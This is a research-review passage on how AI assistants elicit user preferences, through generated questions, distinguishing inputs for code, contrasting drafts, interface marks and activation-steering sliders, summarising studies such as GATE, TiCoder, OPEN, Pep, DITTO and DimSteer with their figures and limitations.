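The main experiment had 388 people, most of them from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. Each person used one method for up to five minutes and then judged a set of test cases. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the queries and predicted each person's judgments from the transcript. Li and colleagues registered their design and analysis in advance.

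| Domain | Participants | Test cases | Methods compared with GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 183 | 16 articles from newspapers and magazines | Written prompt, random labelling, active learning |
| Stealing bread | 121 | 28 situations | Written prompt |
| Email addresses | 84 | 54 addresses | Written prompt |

For the written prompt, participants spent up to five minutes describing their preferences in a paragraph. For random labelling, they said yes or no to articles drawn from a collection of 160,000. The active-learning method sorted the collection into 15 clusters of similar articles and took articles from each cluster in turn. It was a weak example of active learning, because the next article did not depend on the user's earlier answers. In trials with simulated users, though, choosing the articles for which the model's predictions were least certain worked no better.

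### Measuring how well the model learned

The experiment measures accuracy as p(correct), the probability the model assigned to the user's actual answer. If the model assigns an 80% probability to a user accepting an address, p(correct) is 0.8 when the user accepts it and 0.2 when the user rejects it. A method's gain is the average p(correct) over the test cases after the conversation minus the average before it.

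A method that learns quickly is more useful than one that needs the full five minutes, so Li and colleagues computed the gain after each minute and measured the area under the resulting curve. In this made-up example, two methods finish with the same gain:

| Gain after | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min | 4 min | 5 min | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
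| Slow method | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The area is the sum of the average gains in each minute, with the gain starting at zero. For the fast method, the first minute contributes (0 + 0.06)/2 = 0.03 and the last contributes 0.10.

The p(correct) score rewards overconfidence. Suppose a user would say yes to 70% of a group of cases that the model can't tell apart. A calibrated model that reports 0.7 for each case scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. If it reports 0.9 instead, it scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, although it has no more information about the user. A conversation could therefore raise the score just by making the model more confident.

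Li and colleagues also report a measure without this problem, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case the user accepted received a higher probability than a randomly chosen case they rejected. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so extra confidence alone does not raise it. The general pattern was the same, but the gains were smaller, especially for open-ended questions, and varied much more between people. Li and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities. Some of the advantage of open-ended questions on the main measure may therefore come from extra confidence.

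### Results

The table shows where GATE did significantly better at the 5% level, as measured by the area under the p(correct) curve. The 2023 preprint gives some details that the published edition leaves out.

| Compared with | Articles | Stealing bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | Yes, all three query types | Yes, all three query types | Only generated cases |
| Written prompt | Yes, with open-ended questions | No | Yes, with open-ended questions |
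| Random labelling | Yes, especially open-ended questions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Active learning | Yes, especially open-ended questions | Not tested | Not tested |

Yes-or-no questions also scored higher than written prompts in all three domains, but the bread experiment was too small to rule out chance. Part of GATE's advantage was speed. After the full five minutes, it was still generally ahead, but fewer of the differences were significant.

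In the email task, the model's predictions were slightly worse with written prompts than with no information about the user. Outperforming written prompts there doesn't by itself show that a method learned anything about the user.

People who wrote prompts tended to overestimate how much they had covered. In the article task, they rated their coverage of the important points at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward. In the bread task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Participants found GATE no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and they generally found labelling cases or answering yes-or-no questions easier.

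### Why cases helped with email addresses

One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted `user@domain.edu` in the test. Li and colleagues use this example to explain why written prompts did badly. The participant had probably listed the endings that came to mind and stated them as a rule. A model that followed the rule would have rejected an ordinary university address.

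The same example suggests why generated cases did well. Most people have seen enough email addresses to tell whether one looks normal, but few have ever had to state the rules. Labelling a case requires only that judgment, and the test uses the same kind of judgment, so the model has less to infer. With articles, labelling one headline reveals little about a person's other interests, so a statement that applies to many headlines, such as "I like science but not finance", is more useful.

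This explanation is plausible but unproven. Only about 20 people used each type of query in the email task. Generated cases produced a significant gain and the other two types didn't, but this doesn't show that cases were better than questions.

Another transcript shows how a general question can mislead. The model asked whether an email address should contain at least one period after the @ symbol, and the user said no. The user later accepted `user@domain.edu`, which has one. Li and colleagues describe the first answer as noise, and it led GPT-4o, a later model they tried as the predictor, to predict that the user would reject the address. But the user may have meant only that a period isn't required, which would make the two answers consistent. Asking about `user@domain.edu` itself would have shown whether "no" meant "not required" or "not allowed".

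### How far the GATE results extend

The test sets were small, and Li and colleagues wrote two of them themselves. They designed the bread situations to cover a range of moral theories and the email addresses to probe a technical standard, so both sets contain far more unusual cases than a typical user would meet. This probably favours methods that ask about unusual cases. Participants could also look back at their conversations while judging the test cases. Li and colleagues told them to follow their intuition if it differed from what they had said, but could not check whether they did. Anyone who copied their earlier answers would have been easier to predict. A separate comparison showed no sign that GATE had changed what people wanted.

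Simulated users were unreliable stand-ins for people on moral questions. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play personas, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons or a follower of Kant's ethics. The methods that worked best on these personas also tended to work best on people in the article and email tasks. This didn't hold in the task about stealing bread, probably because people's views on such theft don't follow from one moral theory.

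GPT-4 is also an old model. When Li and colleagues gave the original transcripts to GPT-4o, open-ended questions still did significantly better than every alternative on articles, but the email results were weaker. *TO-GATE* (2025) trained a model to ask better questions, but tested it on personas with reference answers from GPT-4. Ellis and Huang tested newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on real people's choices, but did not have the models ask questions. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the GATE experiment with new participants and a model from 2025 or 2026.

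However, according to *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), an hour-long interview did not help GPT-5 predict people's value-laden decisions. In GATE, five minutes of questions about stealing bread improved predictions about stealing bread. The studies differ in many ways, but one possible reason for the different results is that GATE asked about the same kind of decision it later had to predict.

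### Building an edge case

GATE relies on the model to generate a good edge case. An assistant can also construct one by listing plausible readings of the instruction and finding a situation where they call for different responses, then ask the user about it.

Suppose a user tells an assistant that manages their calendar, "Don't book meetings on Fridays." The instruction has at least three plausible readings:

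- **No meetings:** the user wants no meetings of any kind.
- **Quiet time:** the user wants long stretches for work, so a short meeting first thing is fine.
- **Home working:** the user works from home on Fridays, so video calls are fine.

The assistant can then check what each reading implies for different requests.

| Request for Friday | No meetings | Quiet time | Home working |
|---|---|---|---|
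| One hour at the office, 11:00 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ten-minute video call, 9:00 | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| One-hour video call, 11:00 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Ten minutes at the office, 9:00 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |

The first request is a typical example of what the user seems to be ruling out, but asking about it would not separate the readings. The other three would. If the user always answers according to one of these readings, the information gain from a request is

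$$I=-P\log_2 P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the total probability of the readings under which the user would accept. The result is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Suppose the assistant gives "no meetings" a probability of one half and the other two readings a quarter each. The ten-minute video call then has $P=0.5$ and an information gain of 1 bit. The last two requests have $P=0.25$ and gain 0.81 bits each, and the first has $P=0$ and gains nothing.

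The assistant should therefore ask about the ten-minute video call. If the user would refuse it, only "no meetings" remains. If they would accept it, asking about the one-hour video call separates the other two. The assistant needs one question half the time and two the other half.

An edge case should differ from ordinary cases only in the respect being tested. If the ten-minute call were with the user's manager, a "yes" might only mean that the user makes an exception for the manager.

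The more serious risk is that the right reading is missing from the list. Suppose the user wants to keep Friday afternoons free because they collect their children from school. They would accept both video calls, and the assistant would conclude that they work from home. It would then refuse the one-hour office meeting at 11:00, which the user would have gladly attended. Asking about that meeting would have exposed the mistake, but the formula gives the question no value because all three listed readings imply the same answer. The assistant can reduce this risk by letting the user comment on a case as well as accept or refuse it. Here, a comment on the video calls such as "Yes, mornings are fine" would have been enough to reveal the mistake.

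### Distinguishing inputs in programming

In programming, an assistant can write a program for each interpretation of a request and run them all on the same inputs to see whether the results differ. An input that produces different results is called a distinguishing input. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) describes a system that generates test inputs, runs several candidate programs on them, and treats the request as ambiguous if the results differ. A language model then writes a clarifying question based on the difference.

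*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, which shows the user the input itself. In one example, a user wants a function that recognises lowercase letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder asks whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". The user says no, because they had only two groups of letters in mind, and TiCoder discards every candidate program that accepts that string.

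To choose a test $t$, TiCoder counts the remaining programs that pass it, $G_t^+$, and those that fail it, $G_t^-$, and computes

$$s(t)=\frac{\min(|G_t^+|,|G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|,|G_t^-|)}$$

A test on which all the programs agree scores 0, a two-to-one split scores 0.5, and an even split scores 1. If the programs are all equally likely to be right, this score ranks tests in the same order as information gain. With an even split, either answer removes half of the programs.

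Fakhoury and colleagues had 15 programmers look for the correct program among five suggestions. Each did one task without tests, one in which they judged whether two proposed test results were right, and one in which they filled in the results themselves. *Intent Formalization* (2026) later described the participants as professional developers, but nine of the 15 were academics.

| | No tests | Judging proposed results | Filling in results |
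|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks correct | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |

Only the version with proposed results was significantly more accurate than having no tests. Both versions reduced the workload, but the differences in time could be due to chance. Part of the improvement must come from having fewer programs to read, since answering the tests correctly removed one or two of the five. Fakhoury and colleagues also gave participants the descriptions they worked from, so the study measures how well people apply a description, not whether the method uncovers their own preferences.

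People can get edge cases wrong. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed result agreed with it, but half of those who had to fill in the result wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might not have caught the mistake if the proposed result had been 3. After an error like this, TiCoder discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a test.

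They also ran TiCoder on two standard sets of programming problems, using the hidden correct solution to answer for the user. On one set, the share of problems GPT-4-turbo solved on its first suggestion rose from 69.8% to 80.7% after one yes-or-no answer and 83.1% after five, so most of the benefit came from the first answer. The abstract gives an average improvement of about 46 percentage points across models within five answers, but the results listed for the seven models show an average improvement of 33.5 points, even in the version that supplies the correct output whenever a test is wrong. Real users would gain less because they make mistakes.

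### When the model considers only one reading

ClarifyGPT and TiCoder can find an ambiguity only if the model writes programs that behave differently. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows that models often don't. In one problem, the user asks for the maximum value in a list that contains whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept writing programs that return the largest number of any kind, but the problem's author had wanted the largest whole number. Because the programs all agreed, neither method would have asked about the ambiguity.

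Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 on problems whose descriptions other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. On the largest set, a model's ten attempts at a problem behaved identically for 50% to 73% of problems, depending on the model and the type of flaw. For 23% to 55% of problems, all ten attempts followed the same reading, which was wrong according to the original tests.

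Asking questions helped only partly. In conversations with a simulated user, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on the ambiguous problems rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% on the original descriptions. But after one question, the model had settled on a wrong reading of 37.3% of the problems, up from 23.0%. This may happen when the model writes wrong programs that differ only on a minor point. Once the user settles that point, the programs all agree and the model stops asking.

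More attempts would help, but this gets expensive. If $k$ attempts all behave the same way, the assistant can be 95% confident that another attempt has at most a 1% chance of behaving differently only if

$$k\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.99}\approx 300$$

Even 300 attempts would not reveal a reading that the model never produces.

Alternatively, the model can write programs that give different results for the same input. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026), the model first lists the points that a request leaves open. For each point, it writes two programs that resolve it differently and proposes an input. The system runs both programs on it, keeps the input only if the results differ, and otherwise tries again. The user then chooses between the two results.

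Mitsui's example is a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius. The user doesn't say what to do with a negative radius, which one possible program rejects with an error and another uses as given. Both programs return the same volume for a radius of 3.5, so that input doesn't show how they differ. For a radius of −2, one reports an error and the other returns a volume of −33.51, and the user can easily say which they want.

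The check matters because models often name an open point correctly and then propose an input that doesn't test it. For example, to test whether a function that finds the smallest number may reorder the user's list, a model might propose the list 3, 1, 2 and look only at the number returned, which is 1 either way. Mitsui tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on 40 requests, each with one planted gap. Without the check, one model found a distinguishing input for 31 of the gaps and the other for 36, while with it, both found one for 37. The input also has to separate the programs for the right reason, and by that stricter standard Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 34 requests and GPT-5.5 on 36.

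These rates may be somewhat high for ordinary use, because Claude Sonnet 5 also drafted the 40 requests and may be better at finding the kinds of gaps it thinks of itself. Outside programming, there is usually no code to run. A calendar assistant could instead have a language model apply each reading separately to a proposed meeting and discard the meeting as an edge case if the results match, but this check would only be as reliable as the model's judgment.

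Mitsui did not measure how much effort the choices take, and there could be many of them. When models reviewed ten of the requests three times each, they named the planted gap in all 30 reviews, but they typically listed seven open points per review, and 17.3% of the points concerned the planted gap. Some of the others may have mattered too, but a user who wanted the volume of a sphere would not want to answer seven questions first. The assistant therefore still has to estimate which questions are worth asking.

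## Choosing and presenting contrasting outputs

Contrasting options are two or more candidate outputs that the assistant selects because they differ on something the user may care about. The user can respond with a choice, a rating, an edit or a comment. Mitsui's system ends by showing a programmer two results and asking which one they meant. An assistant can do the same with itineraries, plans or drafts of a letter, but the user then chooses by taste and may choose differently on another day.

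### Information gain with unreliable reactions

Information gain was easy to calculate in the calendar example because the user always answered according to one of the listed readings. People comparing two itineraries are less consistent, so the assistant needs the general definition. It starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain the assistant is about the user's preferences $\theta$:

$$H(\theta)=-\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta)$$

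Entropy is zero when the assistant is certain and 2 bits when there are four equally likely possibilities. The information gain of a query $q$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the user's reaction $y$:

$$\mathrm{IG}(q)=H(\theta)-\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,H(\theta\mid y,q)$$

Suppose an assistant thinks a traveller is equally likely to value saving an hour of travel at $10, $30, $50 or $70. It can show the traveller a slow itinerary next to a more expensive one that arrives five hours sooner.

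| Extra price of the faster itinerary | Profiles that prefer it | Gain if reactions always match the true preference | Gain if they match 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 ($40 an hour) | $50 and $70 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| $100 ($20 an hour) | $30, $50 and $70 | 0.81 bits | 0.21 bits |
| $400 ($80 an hour) | None | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, if the traveller's reactions always match their profile, either choice leaves two equally likely profiles, so the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. If reactions match only 80% of the time and the traveller picks the faster itinerary, the $50 and $70 profiles rise from 25% to 40% each, and the other two fall to 10% each. The entropy is then 1.72 bits, a gain of 0.28. Two well-chosen pairs would identify the profile of a perfectly consistent traveller. At 80% reliability, no pair can provide a gain of more than 0.28 bits, so seven pairs would still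 leave some uncertainty.

Using 80% for everyone is a simplification. When the faster flight costs $200 more, a traveller who values an hour at $70 gains $150 by taking it, and one who values an hour at $50 gains $50. The second traveller is more likely to pick the slower flight on a whim.

### OPEN: a statistical model chooses and a language model writes

Statisticians have chosen experiments by expected information gain since the 1950s, a practice known as Bayesian optimal experimental design. The method needs a list of features to ask about, which nobody has written for most everyday tasks. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, a system that uses a language model to generate the list. OPEN, which shares several developers with GATE, was an early attempt to use a statistical model to choose the questions and a language model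 to word them.

Handa and colleagues applied OPEN to recommending news articles. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, in order of likely importance.
2. The program generates many imaginary readers, each with a random weight for every feature. A positive weight means that the reader likes the feature. The weights vary most for the features that GPT-4 ranked highest.
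3. The program considers options that have exactly two of the ten features and looks for the pair of options with the highest information gain. There are 45 such options, which make 990 pairs.
4. GPT-4 turns the chosen pair into an ordinary question and writes an example to go with each option.
5. After the user chooses, the program gives more influence to the imaginary readers who would probably have made the same choice, generates new ones that resemble them, and returns to step 3.

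OPEN allows for inconsistent reactions by using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for noisy choices between two things. If $\phi(A)$ lists the features of option $A$ and $\theta$ contains the reader's weights, then

$$p(A\text{ over }B)=\sigma\big(\theta\cdot\phi(A)-\theta\cdot\phi(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A reader might have weights of 2 for science, −1 for politics, 0.5 for sport and 0 for celebrities. An option with science and politics scores 1, and one with sport and celebrities scores 0.5. With a difference of only 0.5, the reader picks the first option 62% of the time. An option with science and sport scores 2.5, and one with politics and celebrities scores −1, so the reader picks the first 97% of the time. The reader's choice is therefore less reliable when the scores are close.

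In the user study, about 40 people per condition answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real New York Times articles. The researchers kept these held-out choices from the system and used them to test its predictions. As in the GATE experiment, the score rewarded methods that improved quickly.

OPEN did best when it both chose the questions and predicted the choices. Its statistical model made better predictions from participants' answers than GPT-4 did after reading the same conversation. OPEN's pairs also worked better than pairs GPT-4 came up with itself when the statistical model made the predictions in both cases. Results were much worse when participants had to interpret bare lists of features without GPT-4's wording, and one participant reported being thoroughly confused.

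But when GPT-4 made the predictions, the open-ended questions it wrote did far better than either kind of pair. OPEN's statistical model, the better predictor, can't process free-form answers, so Handa and colleagues could not test it with open-ended questions. A current language model might predict preferences from a conversation better than GPT-4 did, which would weaken the case for the statistical model.

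Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features by importance. Predictions from these rankings were less accurate than predictions from the weights OPEN learned. A ranking leaves out how much more one feature matters than the next, which people find hard to state. It may also hide dislikes, since a reader who hates celebrity news might reasonably rank it as important.

### Starting from what other users want

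OPEN initially treats the ten weights as unrelated, so learning that someone likes articles about science doesn't change its guess about health. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) present a method called Pep in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*. Pep learns which preferences tend to occur together from complete lists of other people's preferences. It then uses these patterns to choose questions for a new user with whom the assistant has no history (a "cold start"), and to infer the preferences it didn't ask about.

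One version of Pep sorts people into types. Suppose half of travellers are on business and half on holiday. Of the business travellers, 90% want a flexible ticket and 80% want to arrive the evening before. The figures for holidaymakers are 20% and 10%. If a new traveller asks for a flexible ticket, the probability that they are on business rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 82%. The probability that they want to arrive the evening before rises from 45% to 67%, even though Pep has not asked about arrival. Pep chooses the question whose answer will most reduce its uncertainty about the person.

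Pep asks about one preference at a time and doesn't show contrasting options. In the test, users rated each preference from "strongly avoid" to "strongly prefer", or said they had none. But the same knowledge could help an assistant choose pairs, because OPEN could use it to start with imaginary readers whose weights are correlated.

Bose and colleagues tested Pep on four of the problem sets from PREFDISCO, the benchmark in which personalising an answer often made it worse. Each problem had 20 to 30 possible preferences about how to answer it, and a simulated user cared about only two to four of them. After five questions, each method predicted the user's full list of preferences, and GPT-4.1 wrote an answer based on that prediction. A score of 0 means the answer suited the user no better than a generic one, and 100 means it suited them as well as one written with their real preferences.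 They mainly compared Pep with a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which tried different questions during training and received a reward based on how well the final answer suited the user.

| | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask good questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
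| Typical preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Pep | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

The abstract reports the difference between Pep's score of 80.8 and the 68.5 scored by the model trained by reinforcement learning. In the third row, assuming that every user had average preferences, without asking anything, scored 75.5. Pep's five questions therefore added about 5 points to that baseline, and the model trained by reinforcement learning would have done better on average if it had assumed that its users were typical.

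Bose and colleagues attribute the reinforcement learning model's poor result to the form of its training data. The model received one score at the end of each conversation and had to infer which of the five questions had helped, whereas Pep learned from a separate label for each preference. On the mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning model ended up asking every user the same questions. Both methods had access to the same underlying information, but the comparison doesn't show how reinforcement learning would have done with a reward for each preference it uncovered.

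Changing the next question in response to an answer is not enough either. Another model, trained for general conversation, did this more often than Pep on two of the four sets but scored only 20 to 26. Its questions moved between general topics, such as the user's background and learning style.

Choosing the questions carefully also helped less than using information about which preferences go together. When Pep used this information but asked about preferences at random, it needed six questions to do as well as it did with five chosen ones. Without the information, it barely did better than assuming typical preferences, however many questions it asked. An assistant with information about what similar people want can therefore rely on fairly ordinary questions.

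These results come from simulated users who answered truthfully and always knew what they wanted. Bose and colleagues also removed preferences that three or fewer users held, so the test provides little evidence about people with very unusual wishes. They do not address how to help users form preferences they have not considered.

### The most informative pair may leave out the best option

The assistant can learn a lot from a pair of options even if the user should choose neither. Suppose the traveller from the first table has three flights available.

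| | Price | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | $1,000 | 30 |
| Middle | $1,050 | 26 |
| Fast | $1,200 | 25 |

The fast flight costs $40 for each hour it saves over the slow one, so the four profiles split evenly between them, and comparing the two gains 1 bit if reactions are perfect. The middle flight costs $12.50 for each hour it saves over the slow one, so users with any profile but the $10 one would prefer it, and comparing those two gains 0.81 bits. Nobody would pay another $150 to save the last hour, so comparing the middle and fast flights gains nothing. An assistant that maximises information gain will therefore show the slow and fast flights.

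But the middle flight is best for three of the four profiles. For the fourth, it is only $10 worse than the slow flight, because it costs $50 more but saves four hours worth $10 each. Under the value-of-asking rule, the assistant should buy the middle flight without asking.

OPEN has this separation by design. Every example has exactly two features, so an article combining five of the reader's favourite topics could never appear. That is fine in a questionnaire, where both sides know the purpose is to learn the reader's preferences. But a user who thinks the options are the assistant's best work might accept the better of two poor drafts, or conclude that the assistant is no good. The assistant can avoid this by explaining what the options are for, or by including its current best guess, much as the tools that Viappiani and colleagues studied showed suggestions alongside the best matches.

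### One difference or many

Suppose a user asks for an email to their landlord about broken heating. The assistant writes two drafts that are identical except that one threatens to withhold rent. The user's choice shows whether they want the threat. As with edge cases, any other difference makes the choice harder to interpret. If the drafts also differ in length and formality, the user may have picked the threatening one because it was shorter.

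Both approaches can give the same information gain while telling the assistant different things. Suppose that the user is equally likely to like or dislike the threat, the shorter length and the formal tone, and that all three matter equally. This gives eight equally likely profiles. A pair that differs only in the threat splits them four and four, for a gain of 1 bit. A pair in which one draft has all three features and the other has none also gains 1 bit, because the user likes at least two of the features in four of the profiles. The answer to the first pair settles the user's view of the threat but gives no information about length or tone. If the user picks the draft with all three features in the second pair, each feature has a 75% chance of being one they like. The assistant needs the first kind of answer before it makes a threat on the user's behalf, but the second kind may be enough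 for choosing a rough starting point.

As in the calendar example, drafts that differ in many ways can also prompt the user to mention something that neither they nor the assistant had thought to raise. The user might notice that only one draft mentions their new baby, and reply that the landlord must not find out about the baby because the lease limits the number of occupants.

An assistant could therefore begin with two quite different drafts and ask for comments, then vary one thing at a time where it needs a firm answer. This gives the user more to read at the start. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this order against the reverse.

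### Showing that something can still change

Users react less when an output looks finished. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this with interactive pages that an AI system builds for one person's task, such as a study planner or a budget chart. In a preliminary study, ten people looked at finished pages made with a commercial tool. When the researchers asked what they would change, the participants made 332 requests, but many said that a polished page had not seemed open to change. One participant associated shadows and rounded edges with finished products and said that plain boxes would have invited changes. Another could think of nothing better after seeing the finished version, which illustrates fixation on early examples.

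Kim and colleagues then built DITTO, a system that creates such pages and marks the parts where the user might want something else. It has twelve techniques for doing this. Some are used before the page exists, including clarifying questions, a written plan and a rough sketch of the layout. Others appear in the page itself, such as question marks, empty slots for the user to fill, editable panels and alternative versions of a component. One technique lightly tints a value that the system guessed, such as a weekly budget, so that the user can correct it in place.

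DITTO first assesses the whole task, including how much a wrong assumption would matter and whether the user could have said what they wanted without seeing anything. Claude Sonnet 5 generates a page without marks. Claude Haiku 4.5 then identifies decisions the user never made, drops those with an obvious conventional answer, and chooses how to present the rest. A mark disappears once the user responds to it.

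In an early version, the model chose from a catalogue of techniques and often picked an unsuitable one. It did better when it made six design choices separately. The table shows these choices and what happened when 12 people used the system.

| Design choice | What participants did or said |
|---|---|
| How noticeable a mark is | They acted on 50% of marks that interrupted them and 37% of quieter ones |
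| How finished the page looks | Rough sketches felt easier to change, but some found them unhelpful for pages full of text |
| How much to ask at once | Asking more did not consistently produce more responses, and they cared more about whether the questions were good |
| How often to ask | They acted on 24% of marks at first sight, and on 13% to 15% when a mark they had passed over appeared again |
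| How strongly to ask | They generally preferred marks that proposed an alternative to marks that only signalled uncertainty |
| Where to put a mark | A mark on a component made it clearer what would change |

Each participant did three tasks, one each in learning, planning and writing, for a total of 36 sessions. DITTO showed 330 marks, and participants acted on 139 of them (42%). On average, they rated the marks they had not acted on almost as useful as those they had (3.92 versus 4.02 out of 5). Some had looked at the alternatives and decided they preferred what was already there. A system that learns only from clicks would miss this preference or treat it as a lack of interest.

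Kim and colleagues suggest adapting the marks to the person more than to the task. Differences between participants accounted for 43% of the variation in how welcome the marks felt, while differences between tasks accounted for 4%. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because with 12 participants and only three tasks, purely random ratings would produce shares of about 31% and 6% on average. None of the differences was statistically significant. Participants' ratings over time provide somewhat better evidence, since their ratings in the first two sessions predicted those in the third.

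### Why participants can't say where a preference came from

Participants also rated where 169 of their preferences had come from. They attributed 63% to seeing the mark and said the rest had already been on their minds. At first sight, this suggests that most of the preferences were constructed, meaning that people formed them during the elicitation rather than recalling them.

The wording of the question does not support that conclusion. Participants said whether they already had something in mind or whether seeing the mark gave them the idea. For example, a researcher might have comments on a paper from several co-authors, which DITTO shows as a list and offers to arrange in columns. The researcher may have been frustrated with long lists without thinking of columns, or may have been happy with the list and chosen columns because DITTO offered them. In both cases, seeing the mark gave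 them the idea. But in the first case DITTO helped them express an unstated preference, while in the second they formed a new one and might have wanted something else if they had seen different alternatives.

Better wording would not solve this. To tell the cases apart, participants would have to know what they would have wanted if they had never seen the mark, which they cannot observe. They might also think the mark gave them an idea they had already half formed, or believe they had always wanted something they had only just seen.

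Participants' behavior is just as ambiguous. When they expressed a preference through a mark, they picked one of the alternatives it offered 79% of the time. DITTO may have been good at predicting what people wanted, or its suggestions may have limited what they considered. If it had uncovered lasting tastes, the same person should have made similar choices on different pages. Participants did not repeat their choices more often than chance would predict, but only six pairs of choices were similar enough to compare. The study also did not include a version of DITTO without marks, so it can't show how people's preferences would have developed on their own.

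### Turning differences between drafts into sliders

The marks in DITTO depend on a language model's judgment about what a user might want to change. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) instead takes its options from differences between the model's own drafts. For each writing request, a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, writes 30 drafts. The system records the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while writing, and averages them for each draft. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds up to three directions in which the drafts differ most.

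At this point, a direction is only a list of numbers. A second language model compares drafts from the two ends and gives the difference a short name, such as "Formality". The user sees this name on a slider, with an example from each end. When they move the slider, the system changes the activations $h$ at one layer of the model while it writes a new draft:

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\sum_k \alpha_k\hat v_k$$

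Here $\hat v_k$ is the direction for slider $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is its position, from −1.5 to 1.5. Multiplying by the size of $h$ keeps the change proportional to the size of $h$. The sliders for an urgent message asking colleagues to help fix a crash were urgency, formality and directness. Those for a description of a thunderstorm were vividness, "sensory" and dissonance.

Sixteen people revised five texts with the sliders and the same five by typing instructions. Both methods used the same model, and half of the participants used the sliders first.

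| | Typed instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Median mental demand (1–7) | 5 | 2 |
| Median effort (1–7) | 6 | 2 |
| Median frustration (1–7) | 5 | 2 |
| Median perceived success (1–7) | 6 | 6 |
| Average minutes per text | 5.7 | 3.2 |

The sliders made revision easier, and participants felt equally successful with both versions. No independent readers judged the texts, so the study can't show whether the results were equally good. Participants split eight to eight on which version they would use for their own writing. Those who preferred typing liked being free to explain exactly what they wanted, and several people asked for both sliders and typing. DimSteer does accept typed instructions, but Mallavarapu and Gu told participants to rely on the sliders in that part of the study.

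All 16 participants agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for the same changes in writing. Mallavarapu and Gu's follow-up with eight other people makes this result less striking. They showed the new participants the slider names for four of the texts, next to names that GPT-5.6 Luna had suggested after reading only the writing task. The participants thought they would have come up with 52% of DimSteer's names themselves, and they rated names from both sources as useful about equally often. They rated DimSteer's names as both useful and unexpected in 29% of judgments, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Luna's, which is a promising but small difference. These participants never used the sliders.

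The main study includes a partial check on self-report. Before seeing the sliders, participants wrote down what they meant to change. One wanted a workplace message to have more seriousness, then saw "Formality" and recognised it as what they had meant. Another wanted the storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, and said of the "Dissonance" slider that they hadn't been able to think of how to describe this. In these two cases, the written record shows that the wish came before the slider. A third participant was unsure what to ask for and then decided to try vividness, which could be either the discovery of an existing preference or a new one. Mallavarapu and Gu describe such cases individually but don't report how many of the participants' changes matched what they had written.

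It is also hard to make a slider vary only one thing. Participants gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7 to the statement that sliders changed only what their labels described, which was not significantly above the neutral 4. Moving the "Formality" slider, for example, might also make a message longer. Thirteen of the 16 participants used a view that highlighted the changes between drafts, so they could catch such side effects. An assistant learning from the sliders would also have to check for side effects, or it might record a preference for formality when the user had wanted a longer message.

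DimSteer can only offer differences that appear among its 30 drafts. If every draft of a team announcement opens with an exclamation, there will be no slider for removing it. Richter and Papadakis found the same limitation when a model wrote ten programs that all followed one reading. In an earlier test that Mallavarapu and Gu report, eight people made 245 requests for sliders. The two main directions for each text covered about 44% of the kinds of change requested, and two directions could have covered at most 52%. DimSteer therefore lets users name a slider of their own, and five of the 16 participants did.

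## Interviewing the user before the work starts

DITTO and DimSteer learn what people want from their reactions to a page or a draft. An assistant can also interview the user before starting work, which makes sense when the output is slow to produce or hard to change. Two recent studies of longer interviews led by language models had different results. In one, people preferred social media feeds based on an interview to feeds based on their own descriptions. In the other, an hour-long interview did not help a model predict that person's decisions.

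### A three-stage interview about a feed

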